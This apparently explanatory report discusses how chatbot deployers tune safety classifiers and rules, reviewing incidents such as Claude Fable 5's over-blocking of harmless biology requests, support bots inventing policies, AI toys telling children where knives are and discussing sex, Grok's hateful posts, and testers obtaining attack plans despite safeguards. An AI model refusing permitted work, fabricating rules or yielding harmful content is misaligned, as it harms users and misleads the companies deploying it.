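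The extra review step helped little. With its single threshold raised to 0.765, the system without review refused as many safe prompts as the original review system and let fewer harmful ones through. The review system did slightly better only after the researchers tuned all its thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison.

They then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. They aimed to refuse at most 10% of safe prompts, but both systems refused 14%, and the best review system reviewed nothing. The test portion had only about 100 safe prompts, so the overshoot could be due to chance. Still, a threshold usually performs somewhat better on the examples used to choose it than on new messages.

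The measured miss rate also depends on the choice of harmful examples. With the original review settings, the product answered 0.6% of the AdvBench requests and 18.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions. AdvBench requests are blatant, and Jev gave them an average score of 0.98. A company that tested only with those would greatly overestimate its filter. Counting answers also overstates the harm somewhat, because six of 40 answers that the researchers sampled from the unfiltered model were safe.

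### Filters that disagree

One filter can flag a sentence that another passes, even when both are working as intended. Stranisci and colleagues' audit of training-data filters also covered three filters meant for deployed products: Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. The researchers ran them on sentences from web pages and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

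Agreement between the data filters and the deployed filters was mostly weak. The exception was a list of sexual terms, whose agreement with two of the deployed filters was about 0.5. Each deployed filter flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no data filter had flagged.

Much of this comes from the filters' different policies. On those sentences, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and how groups are represented. A developer who removes objectionable text before training and a deployer who filters the output later may be enforcing quite different ideas of what is objectionable.

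The deployed filters did agree in one respect, which is that they flagged text about some groups more often:

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

This comparison includes only sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged, so the rates for ordinary text would be much lower. Web text about different groups also covers different subjects, so the gaps don't prove that the filters react to the group itself. For example, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, but the list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, many of which may come from sexual advertising.

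Gehman and colleagues found this kind of bias in Perspective API, so the risk to ordinary users is still real. A passenger who complains that a staff member insulted her for being transgender has to mention the subject, and a filter that reacts to it could block her complaint or the assistant's reply.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the deployed filters flagged. One of these described how doctors examine a wart, which Qwen3Guard had marked as controversial. The 91.3% isn't a false positive rate, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for the filters' disagreement on them. They also asked the students whether to remove each sentence from a collection of documents, not whether a company's assistant should say it. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgments.

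A deployer can combine filters that disagree to reduce either misses or false positives. Suppose two filters each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. Blocking whatever either one flags gives 99% recall and about 2% false positives. Blocking only what both flag gives 81% recall and 0.01% false positives. Real filters share many mistakes, so the gain from either rule would be smaller.

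### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It ran classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with a refusal rate per request.

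Anthropic warned that the classifiers would catch harmless requests. It had chosen to send most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Users soon complained, and in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) describes harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

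Another safeguard was hidden from users. Willison (2026) quoted a passage about it from the system card, Anthropic's technical document on the model. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal state, without switching to another model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic reasoned that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical measure would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

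Anthropic changed the policy within days, after researchers objected. It told Fortune (2026) that these requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that software customers would get a reason for each flag. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement quoted by Willison, who would have preferred it to drop this category of refusals. Secrecy had made false positives especially hard to correct. At a rate of 0.03%, 300 of every million requests would be affected, and a customer whose request was flagged by mistake would have seen only a poor answer, with no sign of a flag to report.

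In August, Anthropic released a new biology classifier for Fable 5, which it says reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

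Raising a threshold also reduces false positives, but it causes more misses. Retraining can reduce false positives without adding misses if the new classifier better separates requests it should block from those it should allow. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction was achieved without more misses.

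Filters also miss any harmful traffic they aren't applied to. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a gap in coverage that lasted 11 months. If harmful requests are equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, a filter that catches 95% of them in the 90% of a company's traffic it covers catches 85.5% overall.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

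The rule for setting thresholds helps explain why a stronger model needs a better classifier. If a missed request could do ten times as much damage, and a needless block does the same harm as before, the company should block at roughly a tenth of the earlier probability. An unchanged classifier would then block many more harmless requests, and Fable 5's users had already found the number of these blocks hard to accept.

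### A theorem about external filters

A theorem presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, shows that someone could build a language model for which no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it gives no miss rate for the models that companies use. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI's service missed more than half of the harmful queries in the medical test, since three other external filters caught nearly all of them.

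The theorem doesn't cover filters that use the model's own internal computation. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has one, a probe that sends suspicious requests for a further check. The theorem doesn't rule out a nearly perfect filter of this kind, but that isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

Anthropic also uses Claude itself to check conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies that asks it to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little computation because Claude has already processed the text. On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered most urgent. These figures measure agreement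 with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss.

A 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That is too many for automatic blocking in most products, but Claude gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

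## What has gone wrong in products built this way?

Chatbots in public use have invented company policies, advised businesses to break the law, talked about sex in a toy teddy bear and praised Hitler. Their owners seldom published the system prompts or described the filters, so outsiders usually have to infer which layer failed. The main exception is Grok, whose developer identified the lines of the prompt that it blamed.

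### False statements about the owner's rules

The best-known case closely resembles the refund assistant's false deadline. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded applications after travel. Moffatt spent about C$1,640 on two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

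The only known safeguard was a link in the chatbot's reply to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, the ruling leaves unclear whether it used AI at all. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee later admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The timing and the planned update would both fit a stored answer that somebody had written wrongly, though neither proves it. So although the case is legally important, it is weak evidence about language models.

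New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 on Microsoft's AI service, to give business owners information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The following March, reporters found that it told employers they could take workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports these answers.

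The city's description of the product suggests that a search step fetched official pages for the model to use. If so, the search may have found the wrong page, or the model may have ignored the right one and answered from its training. The reporters could see only the answers, so they couldn't tell which had happened. The answers were also inconsistent. When a lawyer asked whether tenants may withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, the chatbot firmly said no. The reporters later asked the same question twice and got two replies very different from that one. The Markup suggested that the city might be changing the system, but random sampling could also explain the difference.

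The chatbot's page had always warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the story, the city made the warning more prominent and told visitors not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. A reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Presumably the new warning was on the web page but not in the system prompt, so the model had no access to it. Adding the warning to the prompt would probably have fixed this contradiction, but not the chatbot's answer about tips.

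Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers and appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports.

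In April 2025 Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar failure in its customer support. Users were logged out when they switched devices, and at least one wrote to ask why. A reply signed "Sam" said that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. There was no such policy, and Fortune reported that no human had written the email.

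The story spread among programmers, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised publicly and wrote, "We have no such policy." A bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections seems to have caused the logouts. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the user who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support emails.

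Nobody outside Cursor knows what instructions or filters "Sam" had, but the error is easy to understand. Many software companies limit an account to one device, so such a policy is a likely continuation of a complaint about logouts. A filter could have caught the error only by checking the draft against Cursor's complete terms. It would be simpler to have staff review any draft that mentions a policy without quoting a source.

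All three false statements were plausible, and the people who received them had little reason to doubt them. Moffatt discovered the mistake only after paying for the flights.

### Unprompted swearing

In August 2026 a TechRadar journalist was chatting with ChatGPT about an anime series when it used the word "fuck" to stress how awful one character's behaviour was. He had written "God damn" earlier but nothing stronger. Colleagues told him they had noticed the same change, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it, according to his article, *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*.

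This evidence is thin, coming from one newsroom and some forum posts. It fits what earlier research found about conversations, since a mild swear word and a casual subject both make it more likely that the author is a casual person who swears. But an update to the model or its system prompt could also have made swearing more common, and the users' reports aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI may not have considered the swearing a fault, because many adults wouldn't object to a swear word aimed at a cartoon villain.

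For the rail company it would clearly be a fault, though a word list would have stopped the reply. The company should be more concerned that a product's tone can change when the company has done nothing. If it rents a model under a name that always points to the latest version, the model's developer can change its behavior overnight while the five rules stay the same.

### Toys that discussed knives and sex

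Several companies sell stuffed animals and small robots that hold spoken conversations with children. Most of these toys run on language models developed for adults. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four of them for its safety report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) and could fully test three of them. The group asked each toy about dangerous household objects and adult subjects, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

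| Toy | Asked about dangerous objects | In long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | Refused most questions but said where to look for plastic bags | Kept clear limits on subjects |
| Miko 3, a small robot | Said where to find matches and plastic bags | Kept little or no memory of earlier messages |
| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex explicitly and at length |

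(Curio's rocket has nothing to do with xAI's chatbot of the same name.)

Kumma cost $99 and ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model that broke a rule in about a third of Mu and colleagues' handwritten cases. Kumma evidently had some constraints, since in short exchanges it often changed the subject or told the child to ask an adult. But it could refer the child to an adult and still give the information, as when it named the likely places for knives and then recommended asking a grown-up for help. A check that looked only for the recommendation would have passed this reply.

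The constraints failed badly in long conversations. The researchers raised the first sexual topic, and Kumma then went into increasing detail and introduced further topics of its own. Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised by how readily the toy continued. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust protections, so the failure probably involved both the model's training and whatever the toymaker had added.

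The other toys suggest that a deployer can do a lot about this. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits, though it may have used a model from the same developer as Kumma's, since Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. Miko 3 treated nearly every message as if it were the first. This makes it a dull companion but prevents a conversation from drifting, because the model doesn't receive the earlier messages that would shift its behaviour.

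Miko 3 had a different problem, which came from speech recognition passing the wrong words to the model. It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then answered questions about the game, even with the user's age set to five.

OpenAI confirmed in OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) that it had suspended FoloToy after the report for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its toys, spent what it called a full week on review and testing, and resumed sales. Futurism reported that OpenAI had restored the company's access. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

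In *Building AI Toys for Families*, the toymaker FoloToy describes stricter content rules and tighter topic limits, which its servers enforce and users can't change. The repair seems to have worked. PIRG found the bear "better behaved" in a follow-up test, and in November 2026 it reported that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Since FoloToy apparently changed both the model and the rules, it's unclear from the tests which change made the difference. Changing the model alone didn't guarantee safe answers. Users could already select other models in the 2025 tests, and with one from the French company Mistral, Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match.

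Two others of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests failed. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, listed ten places to find knives in a house and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, told researchers where to find bleach and knives. Both toys also gave sexually explicit answers, and their safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

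It was the bunny's second failure in two years. In December 2025, after PIRG's earlier findings, Alilo said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review." PIRG concluded in 2026 that whatever the company had changed was not enough. No public source describes what Alilo changed, so comparing it with FoloToy's repair would be guesswork.

### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's experience in July 2025 is a reason for the rail company to be cautious about adjusting a prompt, even one that has worked for months. xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI edited Grok's public system prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of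 the Nazi references were in replies to posts that had not asked for them.

xAI turned off Grok's replies that day and published an explanation at the end of the week, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see how its behaviour changes, and traced the posts to three lines.

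The first line told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what was already in the post.

All three of these instructions were risky on X, though only the first looks it, and a company could easily put the other two in a prompt for a friendly shop assistant. The post that Grok had to match might be hateful, and so might the whole thread above it. xAI found that the instructions led Grok to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread, and to put engaging the user above its "core values". In the mixture model, a rule to mirror the user's tone increases the weight of every hostile sentence in the conversation, which most system prompts are meant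 to reduce.

A similar instruction, "Match the customer's tone", could cause trouble for the refund assistant. It would work well with most passengers, but with one who is swearing about a cancelled train, it would conflict with the rule on politeness, and the model could follow only one of them.

Outsiders can't fully check xAI's explanation, because the company described its experiments only in outline. xAI blamed the old instructions, while Czopek draws attention to the public edit a few days earlier. Both pushed Grok towards offending people, so their effects could have added up. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This overlaps with the second line but doesn't explain the posts that nobody had prompted.

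The change was in the prompt, but other layers should have limited the damage. A hate-speech filter on the output would probably have stopped many of these posts. xAI didn't mention one in its explanation, so either Grok had no such filter or the filter missed them. Apparently no one tested the combined instructions on a sample of real threads before the update went live, either. The company removed the old instructions, restructured the system and began publishing the new prompt on GitHub. Outsiders can now notice a bad line in the prompt, but they would not have found this fault there, because the old instructions came in through a separate piece of code.

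### What the incidents leave out

These cases prove that such failures happen, but they don't show how often. An assistant that invents a policy once in a hundred replies can produce the same headline as one that does so once in a million, because one customer's screenshot is enough for a news story. None of the reports on Air Canada, MyCity or Cursor gives the number of correct replies.

News reports probably give too much weight to abuse and too little to ordinary errors, because ordinary errors are harder to notice. Everyone who saw Grok's posts knew at once that something was wrong, but a passenger who reads "You have 60 days to claim" has no way to tell that the deadline is wrong. If they miss the real deadline, they may blame themselves or the railway's small print. News reports also seldom cover replies that a filter blocked by mistake, although Claude Fable 5's blocks were common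 enough to get press attention.

The toy tests come closer to measuring a rate. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, found more than a quarter of AI toys' replies unsuitable for children, according to Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*. But those replies came from a risk assessment, and a child who mostly asks for dinosaur stories would presumably get far fewer unsuitable ones. Murray and colleagues caution that the toys they tested gave different answers to the same question at different times, and they describe the replies they printed as only a sample.

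These products can also fail when testers deliberately seek bad replies. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, even though its requests triggered each product's safeguards, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

To estimate how often its assistant gets the policy wrong with its own customers, the rail company would have to sample their conversations and have someone check them against the policy. Published incidents are more useful for deciding what to look for. For example, a company that had read about Cursor would test its assistant with questions the policy doesn't answer, to see whether it makes something up.

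### Who answers for a chatbot's words

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that Air Canada owed this duty because it was selling a service to a customer.

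Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply.

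The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. By this reasoning, a link to the refund policy under each of the refund assistant's answers would help passengers but would not excuse a false deadline.

The ruling held Air Canada to a standard of reasonable care, so it doesn't make a company liable for every false statement. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken such care to keep the chatbot accurate. Rivers didn't say what reasonable care would involve. A rail company that had tested its assistant on hundreds of representative questions and checked each draft against the policy would presumably have a better defence than one that had done neither. It might still lose, since a court could decide that a company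 shouldn't let its assistant state deadlines if it knows the assistant sometimes invents them.

It is also unclear how much a disclaimer would help. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that sets out its fares and conditions, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. A better-prepared company might prove one. New York required visitors to accept the MyCity chatbot's limitations before they used it, and a warning like that could make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer. But a company that invites customers to ask about refunds and then tells them not to believe the reply is asking them to double-check it, a demand Rivers rejected. The company's position would be weaker still if the chatbot told customers they could rely on it, as the one in New York did.

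The case has limited weight as a precedent. It was a small claim decided on written submissions, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada, represented by an employee, did not explain its main argument. Sookman (2024), a lawyer's commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. On that view, the reasoning is easier to extend to language models, because it depends on whose website the statement appeared on, not on how the software produced it.

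At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." Later that month, The Markup published its first findings about the city's own chatbot. The known consequences for the city were political and came nearly two years later, when a member of the new mayor's transition team who had seen the reporting suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money.

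Air Canada was the deployer, and the tribunal had no reason to consider the software's supplier. The toy cases raise the question of what the developer is responsible for. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet Kumma, a teddy bear, ran on one by default. OpenAI enforced its own terms by suspending FoloToy after a consumer group had done the testing. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, argues that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties" to make their technology safe for children. A developer could answer that only the toymaker knows who will use the product and can set its rules. The repaired Kumma supports that answer to some extent, but the Alilo bunny failed a second time, as Cross's argument would predict.

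US regulators had begun questioning developers before the Kumma report appeared. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The order did not find that any of them had broken the law. The following month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban chatbot companions for minors.

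On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe, and to offer refunds to families who already own one. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. Amazon responded that it requires sellers to comply with the law, and eBay said it continually evaluates its policies.

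## When do other methods work better?

Other methods work better when a product needs only a few different replies, or when its model can take costly actions, such as paying refunds. A deployer can restrict the form of each reply, let the model choose only from approved texts, or have an ordinary program check every payment. These methods rule out some failures that a prompt only makes less likely. Fine-tuning and steering, which change how the model itself behaves, give no such guarantee and can also change behaviour that the deployer wanted to keep.

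### Restricting the form of a reply

In constrained decoding, software stops the model from choosing any token that would break a fixed format. The deployer defines the format with a grammar, a set of rules that determines exactly which texts are valid. Suppose the rail company allows only replies of the form "You can claim half your fare within N days", where N is a two-digit number. Once the model has written "within", the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

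$$P_G(v\mid c)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(v\mid c)}{\sum_{u\in A}P(u\mid c)}&\text{if }v\in A\\[2ex]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. The software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The banned-word list that Gehman and colleagues tried also set probabilities to zero, but a grammar is much stricter. It lists what the model may write, so it excludes even insults that nobody thought to ban. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts grammars with prompting and fine-tuning, which only change probabilities. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) supports the grammar's guarantee with a computer-checked proof that its software masks the right tokens.

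The guarantee covers the reply's form, not its truth. Suppose the model gives "28" a probability of 70%, "60" 15%, and words such as "two" the other 15%. Masking the words raises "28" to 82% and "60", the false deadline, to 18%. The company could rule out the wrong number by writing 28 into the grammar, but the reply would still be false for a passenger whose train was only ten minutes late.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract facts from documents into JSON records, then measured whether the records were valid and whether their values were correct. GPT-5.4 produced a valid record 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and it got every value right in fewer than half of the records. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American". The researchers work for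 a company whose own model is in the comparison, though it didn't come first.

Masking can also distort the model's choices. Suppose only two replies are valid, "Claim online" and "Ask staff". Without a mask, the model begins with "Claim" 90% of the time but follows it with "online" in only 10% of those cases. It begins with "Ask" the other 10% of the time and follows it with "staff" in 90% of those cases. It therefore writes each valid reply 9% of the time. With a mask, it writes "Claim online" 90% of the time, because the software chooses the first word without accounting for how likely a valid ending is. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that this distortion is a general property of masking one token at a time.

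Asking for a format can make a model less accurate even without a mask. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested answers to science, mathematics and logic questions in four formats, including JSON. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered the accuracy of six open models by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. The request did not reduce accuracy for most of the recent closed models, although masking made GPT-5.4 nano much less accurate in formats other than JSON. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

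### Answers that a person has approved

A deployer can go further and let the model only choose from texts a person has written. The rail company might write 80 answers and number them. The model reads the customer's message and outputs one of these numbers or a code for "none of these", and a grammar blocks any other output. The software then shows the matching answer, or passes the customer to staff if nothing fits. This reduces the model's possible outputs from $10^{500}$ sequences to 81, and one employee can read every answer in an afternoon.

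Bank of America's assistant, Erica, works in a similar way. It answers customers from a library of more than 700 responses, and over 98% of users find the information they need, according to Bank of America (2025). The bank has updated the system more than 75,000 times since launch, so a library like this takes a lot of upkeep. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* notes that Erica relies on older language-processing methods, while rivals such as JPMorgan Chase have been giving their employees generative models.

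Pre-approved answers are most attractive when someone has to sign off on every statement. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which examines patient-support chatbots under EU rules, says that a company can review and clinically validate every response of a scripted chatbot in advance. It reports no known case of a purely generative model obtaining a classification under the EU's medical device rules. However, a chatbot that retrieves from curated documents had been certified to support diagnosis and treatment decisions, so regulators don't require fixed scripts.

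The method guarantees the wording of each answer, but the model can still choose the wrong one. A passenger whose train was cancelled might get an accurate text about late trains. If the model chose correctly 98% of the time, 40 of the assistant's 2,000 daily replies would be the wrong answer. The person who writes an answer can also make a mistake, as may have happened at Air Canada, and the assistant would then repeat it to everyone who asked.

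### Checks in ordinary code

Suppose the rail company lets its assistant issue refunds. The model should then only propose a payment, by filling in a form with the ticket number. A program looks up the fare and the delay in the company's records, applies the policy, and pays or refuses, so nothing the customer or the model writes can change the policy.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now sells such checks as a service. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how the service compares each request to a tool with the deployer's rules before allowing it. In one example, only a user with the refund agent role can process a refund, and only for less than $200.

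In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how much a program like this helps on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. A small open model with the policy in its prompt broke that policy in 66.3% of the airline bookings, cancellations and other changes it tried to make. With a program checking each change, the figure fell to 2.6%, and on retail tasks it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline figure without the program drops to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer may cover several changes, but the improvement is still large. The agent also completed airline tasks more consistently, because it could try something else after the program refused a change.

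Stronger models gain less from these checks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, mostly because GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Retail success hardly changed. The checks added less than 7% to the running time and less than 4% to the cost.

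The mistakes such programs stop are often ones a refund assistant would make. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a program refused 33 actions across 100 airline conversations. Fourteen were cancellations that the policy didn't allow, and eight were compensation payments of the wrong amount.

Most of the trouble comes from turning a policy into code. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract the rules, and one of its drafts would have blocked every action until the customer had logged in, including the two lookups needed for logging in. Without automatic checks for this kind of fault, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A rule against changing basic-economy bookings remained in the final version and blocked some cabin upgrades that the policy permits. The extraction also produced no rules from two of the eight sections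 of the airline policy, so the program could not enforce anything in them.

Some rules depend on what people said. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the examples of verifying a customer's identity before a refund and getting explicit confirmation before a booking. Checking only the proposed payment can't show whether the customer agreed to it, so PolicyGuard has a language model read the conversation. Yu and colleagues built a checker of that type, which did about as well as their program but made conversations last 74% longer.

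*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system in which code checks facts in the records and a separate model answers narrow questions about the conversation. On telecom support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Results on airline tasks were mixed. The system lets a proposal through unchecked once the agent has used up its revisions, so it makes violations rarer but doesn't prevent them all.

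Code is much better at preventing a wrong step than at producing a right one. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a policy that requires the agent to offer an unhappy customer a service credit before paying a refund. The structured system never paid too early in 30 trials, but it recorded the offer in only 20 of them. An agent without the structure also made the offer in 20 and paid too early only once.

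### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning suits qualities that are easier to show than to describe, such as an agent's tone of voice. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found that tuned models with a shorter prompt did better than untuned models with a long, specific one. The tuned models still needed a prompt, a point that *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) makes more generally. It describes prompting as a search among the behaviours a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a way to change which behaviours are reachable.

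The most useful comparison of methods for making models follow rules is still the one by Mu and colleagues, in which preference training helped Llama 3.1 8B far more than any method without training. But they trained the model to obey system prompts in general, which is different from training it on one company's five rules. The model's developer is better placed to do that general training.

Tuning can also make a model worse in some ways. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make small models include a given concept in their answers. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, with both qualities scored from 0 to 2. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

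| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 |

The last row covers 13 concepts and the others cover 50. Fine-tuning had a somewhat stronger effect than the prompt, but the fine-tuned model's answers strayed further from what the user had asked.

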